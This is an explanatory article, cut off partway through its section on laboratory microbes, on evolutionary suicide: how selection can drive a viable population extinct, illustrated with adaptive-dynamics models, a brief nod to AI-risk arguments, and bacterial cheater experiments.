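# Evolutionary suicide: how selection can destroy the population it acts on, and what this shows about AI risk

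## What is evolutionary suicide, and why does selection not protect a population?

Evolutionary suicide is the extinction of a viable population through selection on its own members. A trait that helps individuals outreproduce their rivals spreads until the population can no longer sustain itself. This can happen without a change in climate or the arrival of a new predator. Biologists know the process mainly from mathematical models, and they disagree about how often it happens in nature. The idea sounds paradoxical because textbooks usually present natural selection as the process that fits organisms to their surroundings.

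Selection occurs when some heritable variants in a population leave more copies than others, so their share of the population grows. It is blind in that nothing in the process represents the population as a whole or aims at any outcome for it. A variant spreads when it has higher relative fitness, meaning that it multiplies faster than its rivals. But the population's survival depends on absolute fitness, which is the number of surviving offspring per parent. Numbers grow when absolute fitness is above one and shrink when it is below one.

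An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose 10,000 insects live on an isolated patch of shrubs and reproduce by cloning. Most eat mature leaves, but a tenth carry a variant that makes them eat buds as well. Buds are rich food, so in any generation a bud-eater has, on average, 0.2 more offspring than a leaf-eater. But eaten buds never become leaves, so every insect has fewer offspring as bud-eaters become more common. If p is the bud-eaters' share of the population, a leaf-eater has an average of 1 − 0.5p offspring and a bud-eater has 1.2 − 0.5p.

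| Generation | Leaf-eaters | Bud-eaters | Total | Bud-eaters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 6,194 | 1,826 | 8,020 | 23% |
| 10 | 2,640 | 2,258 | 4,898 | 46% |
| 15 | 476 | 1,411 | 1,887 | 75% |
| 20 | 32 | 416 | 448 | 93% |

In every generation, the bud-eaters' share of the population rises and the total population falls. The bud-eaters grow in number until the ninth generation. After that their numbers fall too, but their share keeps rising because the leaf-eaters decline faster. The leaf-eaters cannot recover, because a lone leaf-eater among bud-eaters leaves about 0.5 offspring, while a bud-eater leaves about 0.7.

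The insects are under frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's success changes with how common the variants are. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, split the change in a population's mean fitness into two terms. The first is the variance in fitness between the variants, which is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in their fitness and is never negative. The second is the effect of the changing mix on every individual's fitness, which can be positive or negative. For the insects, treated in continuous time, the first term is 0.04p(1 − p) and the second is −0.10p(1 − p). The sum is −0.06p(1 − p), so mean fitness falls as long as both variants are present, because the damage to the shrubs lowers it more than selection raises it.

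The harm can also be milder. In an example from Svensson and Connallon, a new variant does well when rare but worse as it spreads, while its rival's fitness stays constant. Mean fitness rises until the variant reaches half its final share, then falls back to exactly where it was before the variant appeared.

The insects die out partly because the example ignores how a shrinking population usually leaves more food for each individual, which tends to restore fitness. Svensson and Connallon show this with an older model that tracks population size as well as the frequencies of variants. As long as the population survives, it settles at a size where each individual just replaces itself, whichever variants win. Falling fitness therefore doesn't lead to extinction unless something also blocks the recovery, and the formal models are largely about what that could be.

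### The definition and its boundaries

Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, define evolutionary suicide more exactly. Mutants replace residents one after another, moving the population's traits toward and then across a boundary beyond which it cannot persist. At the last step, close to the boundary, a mutant can arise that thrives only while the resident is still abundant. It invades, reduces the resident's numbers, and so removes the condition for its own survival. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a shorter definition, in which selection drives a viable population to extinction. The words "selection" and "viable" are both needed to distinguish evolutionary suicide from several other ways of dying out that look similar.

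In the familiar case, failure to adapt, the surroundings change faster than selection can shift the population's traits, even though selection may be pushing in the right direction throughout. In mutational meltdown, harmful mutations build up in a small population because selection there is too weak to remove them. In the final stage, according to *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, the average individual leaves fewer than one viable offspring, so the population shrinks and accumulates mutations even faster. An evolutionary trap is a once useful trait that has become harmful because the environment changed. For example, turtle hatchlings crawl toward the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be a lit road.

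Self-pollution is harder to distinguish from evolutionary suicide. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) reports that soil microbes in the laboratory can change the acidity of their surroundings fast enough to kill off their own population, an outcome it calls "ecological suicide". This could happen without selection, in a population with a single unchanging genotype.

Much of the evidence shows only that populations decline, not that they go extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière use the term "evolutionary deterioration" when selection gradually lowers a population's numbers and chance events eventually wipe it out. In evolutionary collapse, the population drops suddenly to a low level and stays there, more vulnerable to accidents. They reserve "suicide" for cases where adaptation pushes the population past a threshold and its density falls to zero.

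Their example of deterioration is a forest. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so height spreads. As the average height rises, each tree spends more of its energy on wood and less on seed, and it may take longer to mature. Forests still exist, so they are good evidence that competition can greatly harm a population, but not that it can cause extinction. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) uses "evolutionary suicide" more loosely, for any adaptation by which a population compromises its own persistence, which might include a population that is merely endangered. The strict sense is the useful one here because the interesting claim is that selection can drive a population extinct.

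### From Darwin to the models

It is a mistake to infer that selection protects a population because it favors what is good for each individual. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself", because it acts only for the good of each. Darwin Online's comparison of editions shows that he weakened the sentence in 1872, when he excluded only structures "more injurious than beneficial" to their bearer. Parvinen and Dieckmann call the original view Panglossian, after Voltaire's philosopher who thinks that all is for the best. That criticism is fair if the sentence is about populations, but Darwin wrote about the individual being. His claim therefore doesn't rule out evolutionary suicide, since a bud-eater does better than the leaf-eater beside it at every stage of the population's decline.

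In 1932, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that selection in a rare and scattered species makes organisms better at coping with their environment. But members of a denser species start to compete with one another, and Parvinen and Dieckmann quote his conclusion that "as soon as a species becomes fairly dense matters are entirely different". Dieckmann and Ferrière credit him with the first explanation of how such competition could end in extinction. In the following decade, the American geneticist Sewall Wright expressed the point in terms of population genetics. According to Svensson and Connallon, he was the first to note that selection need not maximize a population's mean fitness and can lower it.

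Many naturalists still explained traits by the good of the species. In a 1962 book, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, and that groups with this restraint outlast groups without it. George C. Williams answered in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In a group of restrained breeders, an individual that breeds at the full rate leaves more young than its neighbours. Its descendants do the same, and restraint disappears from the group. The advantage to the group could preserve restraint only if whole groups died out and others replaced them fast enough to offset this loss, but groups turn over far more slowly than individuals do.

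Most biologists sided with Williams. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on programmed cell death in single-celled parasites, describes the prevailing view that selection adapts individuals but adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, and that competition between individuals usually destroys what cooperation has built. If Wynne-Edwards had been right in general, populations would have evolved restraints on behavior that endangers them. Williams's argument removes any general reason to expect such restraints, but it does not show that populations without them crash.

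In 1994 Matsuda and Abrams published a mathematical model of what they called "runaway evolution to self-extinction". Parvinen and Dieckmann trace two later names for it, "evolutionary suicide" to Ferrière in 2000 and "Darwinian extinction" to Webb in 2003. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, adds another name, "macroevolutionary self-destruction".

Biologists named evolutionary suicide before they had tested whether it happens. *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* (López-Sepulcre and Rankin, 2005) still described the idea as empirically untested, although it pointed to three recent studies that suggested it might occur. The idea is hard to test because a researcher has to follow an adaptation as it spreads and then establish exactly why the population died out.

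### The commons and the levels of selection

The tragedy of the commons is an analogy from economics that William Forster Lloyd set out in 1833 and the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous under that name in 1968. When herders share a pasture, each keeps the whole gain from adding an animal, but all of them share the loss of grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but reduces the value of the forage by 2, a loss spread evenly among them. The owner gains 0.8 overall, while the ten together lose 1. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails.

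Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, apply the analogy to organisms that don't reason. Selection takes the place of the herder's reasoning, because a variant that keeps the benefit and spreads the harm across the group will become more common. The shared resource can be food, a host that parasites exploit, or something the organisms make, such as the enzyme with which yeast cells break down sugar outside their walls. A cheater, in the technical sense, is a variant that uses such a product without helping to make it. In the forest, the light stays the same however tall the trees grow, so the common good is the absence of a contest over height.

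Rankin and colleagues distinguish component tragedies, which lower a group's success but leave it able to persist, from collapsing tragedies, in which the shared resource vanishes. *Melipona* bees are an example of the first kind, since more larvae become queens than would be best for the colony, but the colony survives. The Cape honey bee is an example of the second, since the colony breaks down when workers stop helping and lay their own eggs. Even a collapsing tragedy leads to extinction only if the group cannot live without what it lost. Rankin and colleagues expect component tragedies to be very common, but acknowledge that collapses are hard to observe because they often destroy what a biologist would study. The short list of known cases could therefore mean either that this kind of extinction is rare or that it leaves little evidence.

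Human herders can negotiate, or tax the extra cow. Other organisms sometimes reach a similar result without agreement. In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which removes the benefit of laying them. Relatedness also helps, because a variant that damages a group of close kin damages other copies of itself. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank, 2010) describes the tension that such mechanisms have to ease. An individual's success depends both on how much it wins from its neighbours and on how productive the whole group is, so it can still gain by taking a larger share of a shrinking total.

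Biologists describe this as a conflict between levels of selection. Selection can act on anything that varies, multiplies and passes on its traits, including genes within a genome, cells within a body, organisms within a group and, more slowly, whole species. A trait that spreads at one level may be disastrous at the next level up. In cancer, for example, a line of cells multiplies faster than the cells around it and kills the body it depends on.

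Selection among species might weed out the self-destructive ones. Haldane thought so in 1939, when he wrote that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted", since a species that became too efficient might eat up its food and starve. *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007) opens with that remark and models a species whose members waste effort on fighting one another. When the species lives alone, it evolves more fighting and loses little in numbers, but the same evolution drives it extinct when it has a competitor whose members waste no effort on fighting. In simulations of many species, the survivors are those whose members gained least from fighting. Selection among species does remove self-destructive ones, but only after they have weakened themselves, and it does nothing to stop the next harmful variant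 from spreading within a species that remains.

Nothing at any of these levels aims at extinction or at avoiding it. One argument about artificial intelligence holds that if blind selection can destroy the population it acts on, then an AI system's lack of desires does not guarantee safety. How much such cases show about the danger from a process that has no goals depends first on whether selection can drive a population all the way to zero, since a fall in numbers often eases conditions for the survivors.

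## How do mathematical models lead a population to extinction by selection?

A model of evolutionary suicide has to include something that stops a shrinking population from recovering. In most models, selection pushes a trait steadily toward an extinction threshold, a trait value beyond which the population can't sustain itself. The threshold often results from an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when the population is sparse, for example because they can't find mates. If the effect is strong enough, a population below a critical density keeps shrinking however much food is left.

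### Adaptive dynamics

Most of these models use adaptive dynamics, a method that treats evolution as a series of contests between a common type and a rare one. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) sets out the usual assumptions. Individuals reproduce by cloning, so offspring are identical to their parents except for rare mutations. The resident is the variant that currently makes up the population. Because mutations are rare, its numbers have time to settle before the next mutant appears. They may settle at a constant level, into a repeating cycle, or into irregular but bounded fluctuations, known as chaos.

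The settled resident determines the environment a newcomer meets, such as how much food is left and how crowded the space is. One mutant among many residents has almost no effect on that environment, so a modeller can calculate the mutant's invasion fitness, its long-term growth rate while it is rare. A mutant with negative invasion fitness dies out, while one with positive invasion fitness can spread, although it may still die out by chance while there are only a few copies. Vitale and Kisdi explain in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* that a successful invader normally replaces the resident, as long as the two differ only slightly and selection clearly favors one direction. The invader's numbers then settle, the environment changes to match, and the next mutant meets the new conditions.

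The resident's long-run growth rate is zero because its numbers have settled. Modellers compare this zero with the invasion fitness of slightly different mutants. The slope between them, called the selection gradient, gives the direction in which the trait will evolve. The calculation leaves out the size of the population that the mutant would form after taking over, so a mutant can have positive invasion fitness even if a population made up entirely of such mutants would die out.

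The slope also affects the speed of evolution. *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics* (Nguyen and Vural, 2021) starts from the standard equation, in which a trait's rate of change is proportional to the mutation rate, the variance of the mutations' effects, the number of individuals and the slope. A shrinking population therefore evolves more slowly, because it produces fewer mutants, but in the same direction.

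### A consumer that harvests too much

Parvinen and Dieckmann apply this method to a consumer with density C that feeds on a living resource with density N. With a single type of consumer, their equations are:

dN/dt = N × [aN/(1 + N) − d − d₂N] − sNC

dC/dt = esNC − (m + m₂C)C

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two densities change. The resource's birth rate per individual, aN/(1 + N), is close to zero when the resource is scarce and rises toward a as it becomes dense, which is the Allee effect. Its death rate per individual is d plus d₂N from crowding. The evolving trait, s, is how intensively each consumer harvests, and e is how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring. Consumers die at a basic rate m, plus m₂C from competition with one another. The published values are a = 18, d = 1, d₂ = 8, e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and m₂ = 6, in arbitrary units. Without consumers, the resource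 settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125 and dies out if it starts below that.

Suppose a rare mutant harvests at intensity s′ while the resident harvests at s. The mutant's invasion fitness is

r = es′N − m − m₂C

where N and C are the densities that the resident has produced. The resident's own growth rate is zero, so esN must equal m + m₂C. Substituting this into the formula gives r = e(s′ − s)N. Both e and N are positive, so a mutant that harvests more than the resident always gains. If residents harvest at intensity 3, for example, a mutant at 3.1 grows at about 0.06 per unit of time. The resulting loss of food falls on every consumer equally, so it doesn't reduce the mutant's advantage over the others.

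The next table shows what this does to the population. Its values are calculated from the published equations and parameters, since Parvinen and Dieckmann present their results as graphs. The last column gives the resource density at a second, unstable balance point, where a small further loss of resource leads to collapse.

| Harvesting intensity s | Consumer density | Resource density | Resource density at the unstable balance point |
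|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.963 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.848 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.672 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.434 | 0.207 |
| 4.283 | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.291 |
| above 4.28315 | none | none | none |

The consumer population is largest when s is about 3.1, but selection keeps raising s because, by the formula for r, harvesting slightly more is an advantage at every intensity. The advantage of harvesting 0.1 more shrinks from about 0.087 when residents harvest at 1 to about 0.027 at the threshold, but it never reaches zero. As s rises, the two balance points get closer together, and at s = 4.28315 they meet and disappear.

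The last step is like the earlier ones. Residents that harvest at an intensity of 4.25 keep the resource at a density of about 0.335, and a mutant that harvests at 4.3 can grow in that environment. Once the mutant has taken over, no combination of consumer and resource densities is sustainable. Its descendants eat the resource faster than it can renew itself and push its density below 0.125. From then on, the resource would die out even if every consumer vanished, so the consumers starve. Just before harvesting passed the sustainable limit, consumer density was 0.174, higher than at an intensity of 1.

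### Why the loss of viability has to be abrupt

The consumers in this example drop from a moderate density to zero in a single evolutionary step. Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed in 2001, and again with Dieckmann in 2002, that in a wide class of models, evolutionary suicide requires such an abrupt drop. If a population's density declines smoothly to zero as its trait approaches the boundary of viability, selection cannot push the trait across that boundary.

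To see why, imagine a population whose density falls smoothly to zero. Close to the boundary, few residents remain, so a mutant has almost no competitors. A mutant from beyond the boundary cannot sustain itself even when alone, so its invasion fitness is negative and it dies out. A mutant slightly further inside the boundary does better than the resident, so selection pushes the trait back. The same logic applies to trees that compete for light. In a forest thinned to a few scattered trees, there would be almost no neighbors to shade, and a shorter tree that grew less wood would leave more seed. The advantage of the harmful trait would disappear along with the competitors. If the loss is abrupt, competitors are still common at the threshold, so outcompeting them is still an advantage.

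Vitale and Kisdi point out that an abrupt collapse does not always end in extinction, because a population that loses one stable state may drop to a lower one and persist there. Evolutionary suicide also requires selection to push the population toward the threshold, and in some versions of their model it pushes the population away.

In 2016, Boldin and Kisdi analysed an exception among pathogens with frequency-dependent transmission. In such models, the spread of infection depends on the share of hosts that are infected, not on how densely the hosts live. Competition between strains therefore doesn't weaken as the host population shrinks, and a harmful strain can keep its advantage until the hosts are extinct.

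A population can also evolve into a position from which another species displaces it. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes how this can happen to predators that change their diet as they grow. The young compete with another species for food, and the adults eat that species. A body that is good for one way of feeding is poor for the other. If the adults eat only this prey, they keep it so scarce that the young have plenty of food while the adults go hungry. Selection then improves the adults' hunting at the expense of the young's feeding, until the predator population crosses a threshold and collapses. The prey multiply and keep the shared food too scarce for young predators to grow, so the predators cannot return.

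If the adults can also live on the shared food, the predators may eliminate the prey. Their ability to hunt is then useless, and selection favors better feeding by the young at its expense. Eventually the adults hunt too poorly to stop the prey species from coming back, and it outcompetes the predators and drives them extinct.

### Extinction under optimizing selection

In the harvesting example, a consumer's growth depends on both the amount of food and the number of competitors. Parvinen and Dieckmann also studied what happens when growth depends on only one feature of the environment. Selection is then optimizing, which means that it always increases some fixed measure of the trait. They show that optimizing selection can lead to extinction, although in some models it maximizes the size of the population.

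The first example is the same model without competition between consumers (m₂ = 0). The invasion fitness becomes es′N − m, and only the density of the resource matters. Selection maximizes s, which minimizes the amount of resource a consumer needs to survive. The ecologist David Tilman described this as a rule that, among consumers limited by one resource, the type that leaves the least of it behind wins. The winner can endure the worst conditions, but it can still be so efficient that it destroys its own supply.

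The collapse happens differently here because two balance points cannot meet and vanish under optimizing selection. At low harvesting intensities, both species settle at constant densities. When s reaches about 0.2222 (derived from the published equations), their densities begin to cycle. Consumers multiply, run the resource down and starve, and the resource recovers. The swings grow as s increases, and at about 0.2238 the resource no longer recovers from the low point. This threshold is much lower than 4.28 because consumers become far more numerous when they don't kill one another through competition. Their density is about 4.5 when the cycles begin.

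In their second example, selection doesn't even depend on frequency. It is a modified version of the Ricker model, which biologists developed to predict fish stocks. If the population's density is x in one generation, in the next it is

s × x² × e^(−x)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. One factor of x represents the difficulty of finding a mate in a sparse population, and e^(−x) represents crowding. When two variants compete, the ratio of their growth rates is always the ratio of their values of s, whatever the density and whichever is more common. A higher s therefore always wins.

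As s rises, the population begins to alternate between high and low numbers and then fluctuates chaotically. The extinction threshold is about s = 19.63. A density of 2 produces the largest possible next generation, which is 10.63 at the threshold. Crowding then reduces the following generation to 0.054, the critical density below which mates are too hard to find. At s = 20, the density goes from 2 to 10.83 and then to 0.047, below the critical density, which is now 0.053. Over the next five generations it falls to 0.041, 0.033, 0.021, 0.009 and 0.001.

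Evolutionary suicide doesn't require a harmful variant whose advantage depends on how common it is. In the modified Ricker model, selection steadily raises the growth rate until the population's numbers swing so widely that it dies out. Parvinen and Brännström found a similar crash in a model of animals choosing sites, such as maggot flies choosing fruit to lay eggs in. In one version, only pairs can reproduce, so a third arrival prevents all three from reproducing there. Selection favors individuals that avoid sites that already have two occupants. Under some conditions, this avoidance changes the swings in numbers until a peak leads to a crash below the critical density.

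In another version of the model, groups of three can also reproduce, but have fewer offspring in total than a pair. Suppose that members of a pair have 8 offspring each and members of a trio have 5. An animal that joins a pair gains 5 offspring, but the other two lose 3 each. Joining can still be its best option, because it may run out of time if it keeps searching. As joining becomes more common, the population produces fewer offspring, until the stable state disappears. This is a tragedy of the commons, and the population loses viability much as it does in the harvesting example.

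The outcome can also depend on which trait raises the growth rate. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, derived a similar growth parameter from two individual traits, egg survival and harvesting effort, and selection increases both. Higher egg survival can cause chaos and then evolutionary suicide. Greater harvesting effort only shrinks the population, without changing its pattern of growth, until chance events eliminate it, which is deterioration in Dieckmann and Ferrière's terms. A model with only the combined parameter would not distinguish these two routes to extinction.

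### Prey that become too timid

The trait that destroys a population need not be greedy. In another of their 1994 papers, Matsuda and Abrams modelled prey that evolve to feed less because feeding exposes them to predators. Vitale and Kisdi call it the earliest example of evolutionary suicide. If n is the density of the prey and c is their foraging effort, then

dn/dt = n × [B(c) − d − δn − cβp/(1 + cβhn)]

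The birth rate B(c) rises with foraging effort, then levels off. The next two terms are deaths from causes other than predation, including crowding. The last term is the risk of being eaten, which depends on the predator density p, the rate β at which predators catch prey, and the time h they need to handle each catch. Predator density stays constant because other food sustains the predators.

The handling time creates an Allee effect. Each prey animal is fairly safe when prey are plentiful, because most predators are busy eating, but more predators are searching when prey are scarce or hard to catch. A prey animal that forages less than the others is less exposed, so it leaves more offspring if predators are numerous enough. As the whole population becomes less active, however, predators catch fewer prey and spend more time searching, which makes foraging more dangerous and favors even less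 of it.

With one of the published sets of parameters, the equation gives a prey density of 2.0 when foraging effort is 4, 1.2 when it is 2, and 0.78 when it is 1.6. No stable density exists when effort is just below 1.58. Selection favors lower effort throughout this range, so the population evolves to the threshold and collapses. The prey could survive among the same predators at low density with an effort between about 0.33 and 0.67, and evolution within that range has a stable endpoint, but small mutations cannot carry the population across the gap between 1.58 and 0.67.

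Vitale and Kisdi extended the model and found limits on when evolutionary suicide can occur. If the density of predators is constant, selection can drive the prey extinct only by lowering their effort, however the birth rate depends on effort. Suicide is impossible if the predators need no time to handle prey, because the Allee effect then disappears. It also doesn't occur in the original model if the predators depend entirely on the evolving prey, because the predators then decline along with the prey. Prey that have trouble finding mates are a possible exception, since they have an Allee effect of their own.

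The predators therefore need another source of food, but not every source works. If both kinds of prey live in the same place and the predators catch whichever they meet, the common kind keeps them busy and so protects the rare one. Vitale and Kisdi got the original result when the predators hunted the two kinds separately, for instance in different habitats or at different times of day. They then varied how much the predators benefited from eating the evolving prey. With one set of parameters, evolutionary suicide still occurred over a wide range of values. With another, a small benefit changed how the population collapsed, and with a slightly larger one the prey could not survive at any level of effort.

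The extended model also produced an indirect kind of suicide, which a study of only the evolving prey and their predators would miss. These two species start out alone, in conditions where the prey cannot evolve to extinction. As the prey evolve to be less active, they support fewer predators, and eventually there are so few predators that a second prey species can move in. The second species sustains the predators regardless of what happens to the first, which keeps evolving to be less active and dies out.

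### Partners that harm each other

*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model*, by Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), applies the question to species that can help each other. Plants are good at collecting carbon, and the fungi on their roots are good at collecting phosphorus. Each species needs both nutrients and grows only as much as the scarcer one allows. Individuals can give their partner some of the nutrient they specialize in, or take some of that nutrient from their partner, and selection acts on how much they give or take. Grasso and colleagues tested 231 combinations of how well each species collects the other's specialty.

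In 66% of the combinations, a stable exchange evolved that benefits both partners. In 25%, there was no stable strategy, and one or both populations died out. Extinction was also possible in most of the remaining combinations, depending on the populations' starting strategies. Many of the extinctions happened when both partners were taking resources from each other. This seems strange, because a plant that takes carbon already has more than it can use.

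This happens because each organism benefits from harming a partner that harms it. Suppose a plant and a fungus each have a mass of 1. Each collects 1 unit of its specialty and 0.8 of the other nutrient per unit of its mass. If neither takes anything from the other, both reach a mass of 3.24 after two steps of growth. If each takes 0.3 of its specialty from the other per unit of its own mass, both reach only 2.25. If the plant alone then stopped taking, it would reach only 2.16, because the fungus would grow larger and take more phosphorus, its specialty, from the plant. If the plant alone increased its taking to 0.4, it would reach 2.28. The same is true for the fungus, so selection favors more taking by both. When both take 0.4, they reach 1.96, and when both take 0.8, they don't grow at all, which the model treats as extinction.

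Escalation was more common when the partners depended less on each other. No stable strategy existed if either partner could collect the other's specialty at 95% or more of the specialist's rate. The model left out partner choice and punishment, which biologists often think are necessary for such cooperation to last. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that adding them might change the outcome in the cases that ended in extinction.

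### What prevents extinction in the models

The simplest safeguard is for the trait to harm the individuals that carry it, but the size of the harm and how it grows with the trait both matter. Suppose that in the first harvesting example each unit of harvesting intensity adds a fixed amount to a consumer's death rate. Selection still favors more harvesting, because the resident population can sustain itself only if consumers gain more from each unit of harvesting than they lose through the higher death rate. Harm that rises faster than the benefit can stop harvesting from increasing. If harvesting at intensity s adds 0.1s² to the death rate, s settles at about 3.5, with a consumer density of about 0.19, and the population survives.

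Parvinen and Dieckmann list several other safeguards from the modelling literature. When two traits evolve together, one can restrain the other, as when females evolve resistance to harassment by males. If a population is divided into many patches, individuals can leave a patch where conditions are bad. If individuals stay close to where they were born, their neighbours tend to be relatives, which favours restraint. This last safeguard depends on limited dispersal, which is a product of selection and could change.

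Cannibalism protects the predators that change their diet as they grow. When adults also eat the young of their own species, they no longer keep the competing prey as scarce, so young predators have more trouble finding food. Selection then stops improving adult hunting at the expense of the young's feeding. In the version where the prey had disappeared, cannibalism favors adults that keep their ability to hunt. Without cannibalism, evolution stopped just before the threshold for some parameter values, but so close to it that a modest disturbance or one larger mutation would push the population over.

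New mutations can also help a population survive. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues, 2017) models cooperators and defectors in a population that can grow, shrink or die out. Defectors have the advantage in any mixed group, but if selection is strong enough, mutations that steadily produce new cooperators can keep the population alive for a long time. Adaptive dynamics cannot represent this rescue well because it assumes that mutations are rare.

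Dormancy might work in a similar way, since inactive cells could restart a population after the active ones have crashed, but this is still a conjecture. In an earlier model, bacteria that pass genes that reduce their fitness directly to one another could undergo evolutionary suicide. *A stochastic adaptive dynamics model for bacterial populations with mutation, dormancy* (Blath, Paul and Tóbiás, 2023) adds dormancy to that kind of model, but its theorem applies only while the population stays close to the size its environment can support, so it doesn't cover extinction.

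### Warning signs and the question of frequency

A population approaching a threshold where two balance points meet usually declines gradually before it collapses. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that managers could treat this decline as an early warning. In the harvesting example, however, consumer numbers rise for most of the approach to the threshold, and at the end they are only about 40% below their peak. The resource is a better indicator because it declines from the start.

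A population that is cycling or fluctuating chaotically may not decline gradually before it dies out. The warning is then a change in the size or timing of the fluctuations, which can come late. In the harvesting model without competition, the cycles begin less than 1% below the intensity at which the population dies out. Warning signs are even harder to interpret in communities of many species. In simulations of 100 species adapting to one another, Nguyen and Vural used each species' initial rate of decline to predict which would disappear first, and were right only 54% of the time. Including the indirect effects of other species' evolution raised this to 93%, but requires knowing how the species affect one another and how those effects are changing. None of these signs is specific to evolutionary suicide, since a harsher environment can also make numbers fall or fluctuate.

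The models are good evidence that selection can drive a population to extinction, and in most cases the result holds when the parameters change slightly. However, they are poor evidence about how often this happens in nature. In the plant and fungus model, 25% of combinations had no stable strategy, but the modellers chose the grid of combinations, and nobody knows how real species are distributed across it. Parvinen and Brännström found that selection on the choice of sites usually makes populations more stable, and that extinction required special conditions.

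The outcomes also depend on functions that nobody has measured. Vitale and Kisdi describe the link between foraging effort and birth rate as the least justified part of the timid-prey model. Nguyen and Vural criticize simulations in this field more broadly, because they rely on many questionable parameters and their results can be sensitive to the exact values. They add that adaptive dynamics strictly applies only to asexual organisms in well-mixed communities with rare mutations. Many animals and plants don't meet these conditions because they reproduce sexually and live in scattered groups.

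Estimating how common evolutionary suicide is would require knowing how many populations can collapse abruptly, whether from a strong enough Allee effect or another cause, and in how many of those selection moves the population toward the threshold. It would also require knowing how often a trait's disadvantages to the individual, its effects on relatives, or population structure stop the process in time. Parvinen and Dieckmann accept that evolutionary suicide could be fairly common, but note how hard it is to tell from fossils why a species died out. A direct test needs a population that reproduces quickly enough for an observer to watch a mutant take over, and a comparison population that lacks the mutant and survives under the same conditions.

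## Has selection destroyed populations of microbes in the laboratory?

Experiments with bacteria have come close to directly testing whether selection can destroy a population, and in a few of them whole populations have died out. Microbes are useful for this because they go through many generations in a week and a researcher can grow the same strain with and without a harmful variant. Most of these experiments use cheaters, which benefit from a shared product without making their share of it. If a population can't live without the product, the spread of cheaters should make the population collapse.

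### Myxococcus and the failure to form spores

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that survives starvation by cooperating. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into tough spores. The others die or remain ordinary cells. The cells coordinate this with signal molecules, but some mutants make too little of the signal. These mutants form few or no spores on their own, but when they are mixed with normal cells, they respond to their neighbors' signal and form more than their share of the spores.

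Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed such mixtures through five cycles of starvation and regrowth. Velicer's laboratory describes the design in *MyxoEE-2*. Each of three genetically distinct cheaters started as 1% of a population, with a normal strain as the other 99%. In each cycle, the cells grew in rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates, after which the spores germinated.

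The mixtures had four outcomes. In some, the cheaters persisted at a high frequency and total numbers barely changed. In others, they persisted after severely disrupting the population. Sometimes a crash eliminated the cheaters but left normal cells alive, and sometimes nothing survived. Extinction can happen because fewer cells make the signal as the cheaters' share grows. The whole population then forms fewer spores, and eventually there may be none left to germinate.

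Accounts differ on how common total extinction was. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reported that most of the mixed populations died out entirely. *MyxoEE-2* gives no such count and emphasizes coexistence and the crashes that removed only the cheaters. An experiment with three cheaters and one cooperator couldn't establish a general rate. It does show that a cheater's spread isn't enough to predict extinction, because different cheaters had different effects on the same normal strain. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) later supported the basic finding, reporting that laboratory experiments have repeatedly shown *Myxococcus* cheaters increasing rapidly, in some cases with large crashes and extinctions.

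Mixtures of strains can also die out without cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, starved nine natural strains in every possible pairing. All nine formed spores well alone, but in most pairings each strain harmed the other, and total spore production fell, in some cases to nothing. The strains came from distant places, so the deaths show what happens when separate populations meet and are only weak evidence about selection within an established population.

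### A collapse in continuous culture

Most laboratory cultures can't show extinction of this kind. In a closed flask, bacteria multiply until the food is gone and then stop. Cheaters may stop the growth early, but nothing removes the cells that are already there. So researchers have often measured only the cheaters' relative fitness and inferred that a collapse would follow.

Researchers can watch the collapse in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which a pump feeds fresh medium at a constant rate while the same volume of culture flows out. The outflow carries away cells of every kind, so a population has to keep growing to maintain its numbers. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, used a 100-milliliter vessel with a flow of 12 milliliters an hour. At that rate the bacteria had to double every 5.8 hours to maintain their density, which would halve in that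 time if they stopped growing.

The bacterium was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and its only food was gelatin, a protein too large for the cells to absorb. Normal cells secrete enzymes called proteases that cut the gelatin into usable pieces. They do this only when they are dense enough, and they detect their density through a shared chemical signal, which is called quorum sensing. The cheaters lacked a working copy of *lasR*, the gene for the protein that receives the signal, and made no protease. Normal cells grew to an optical density (the cloudiness of the culture, which roughly indicates how many cells it holds) of about 0.8, while cheaters alone stayed near their starting density of 0.05. When the two grew together, the cheaters rose from 1% to 4.3% of the population in 36 hours.

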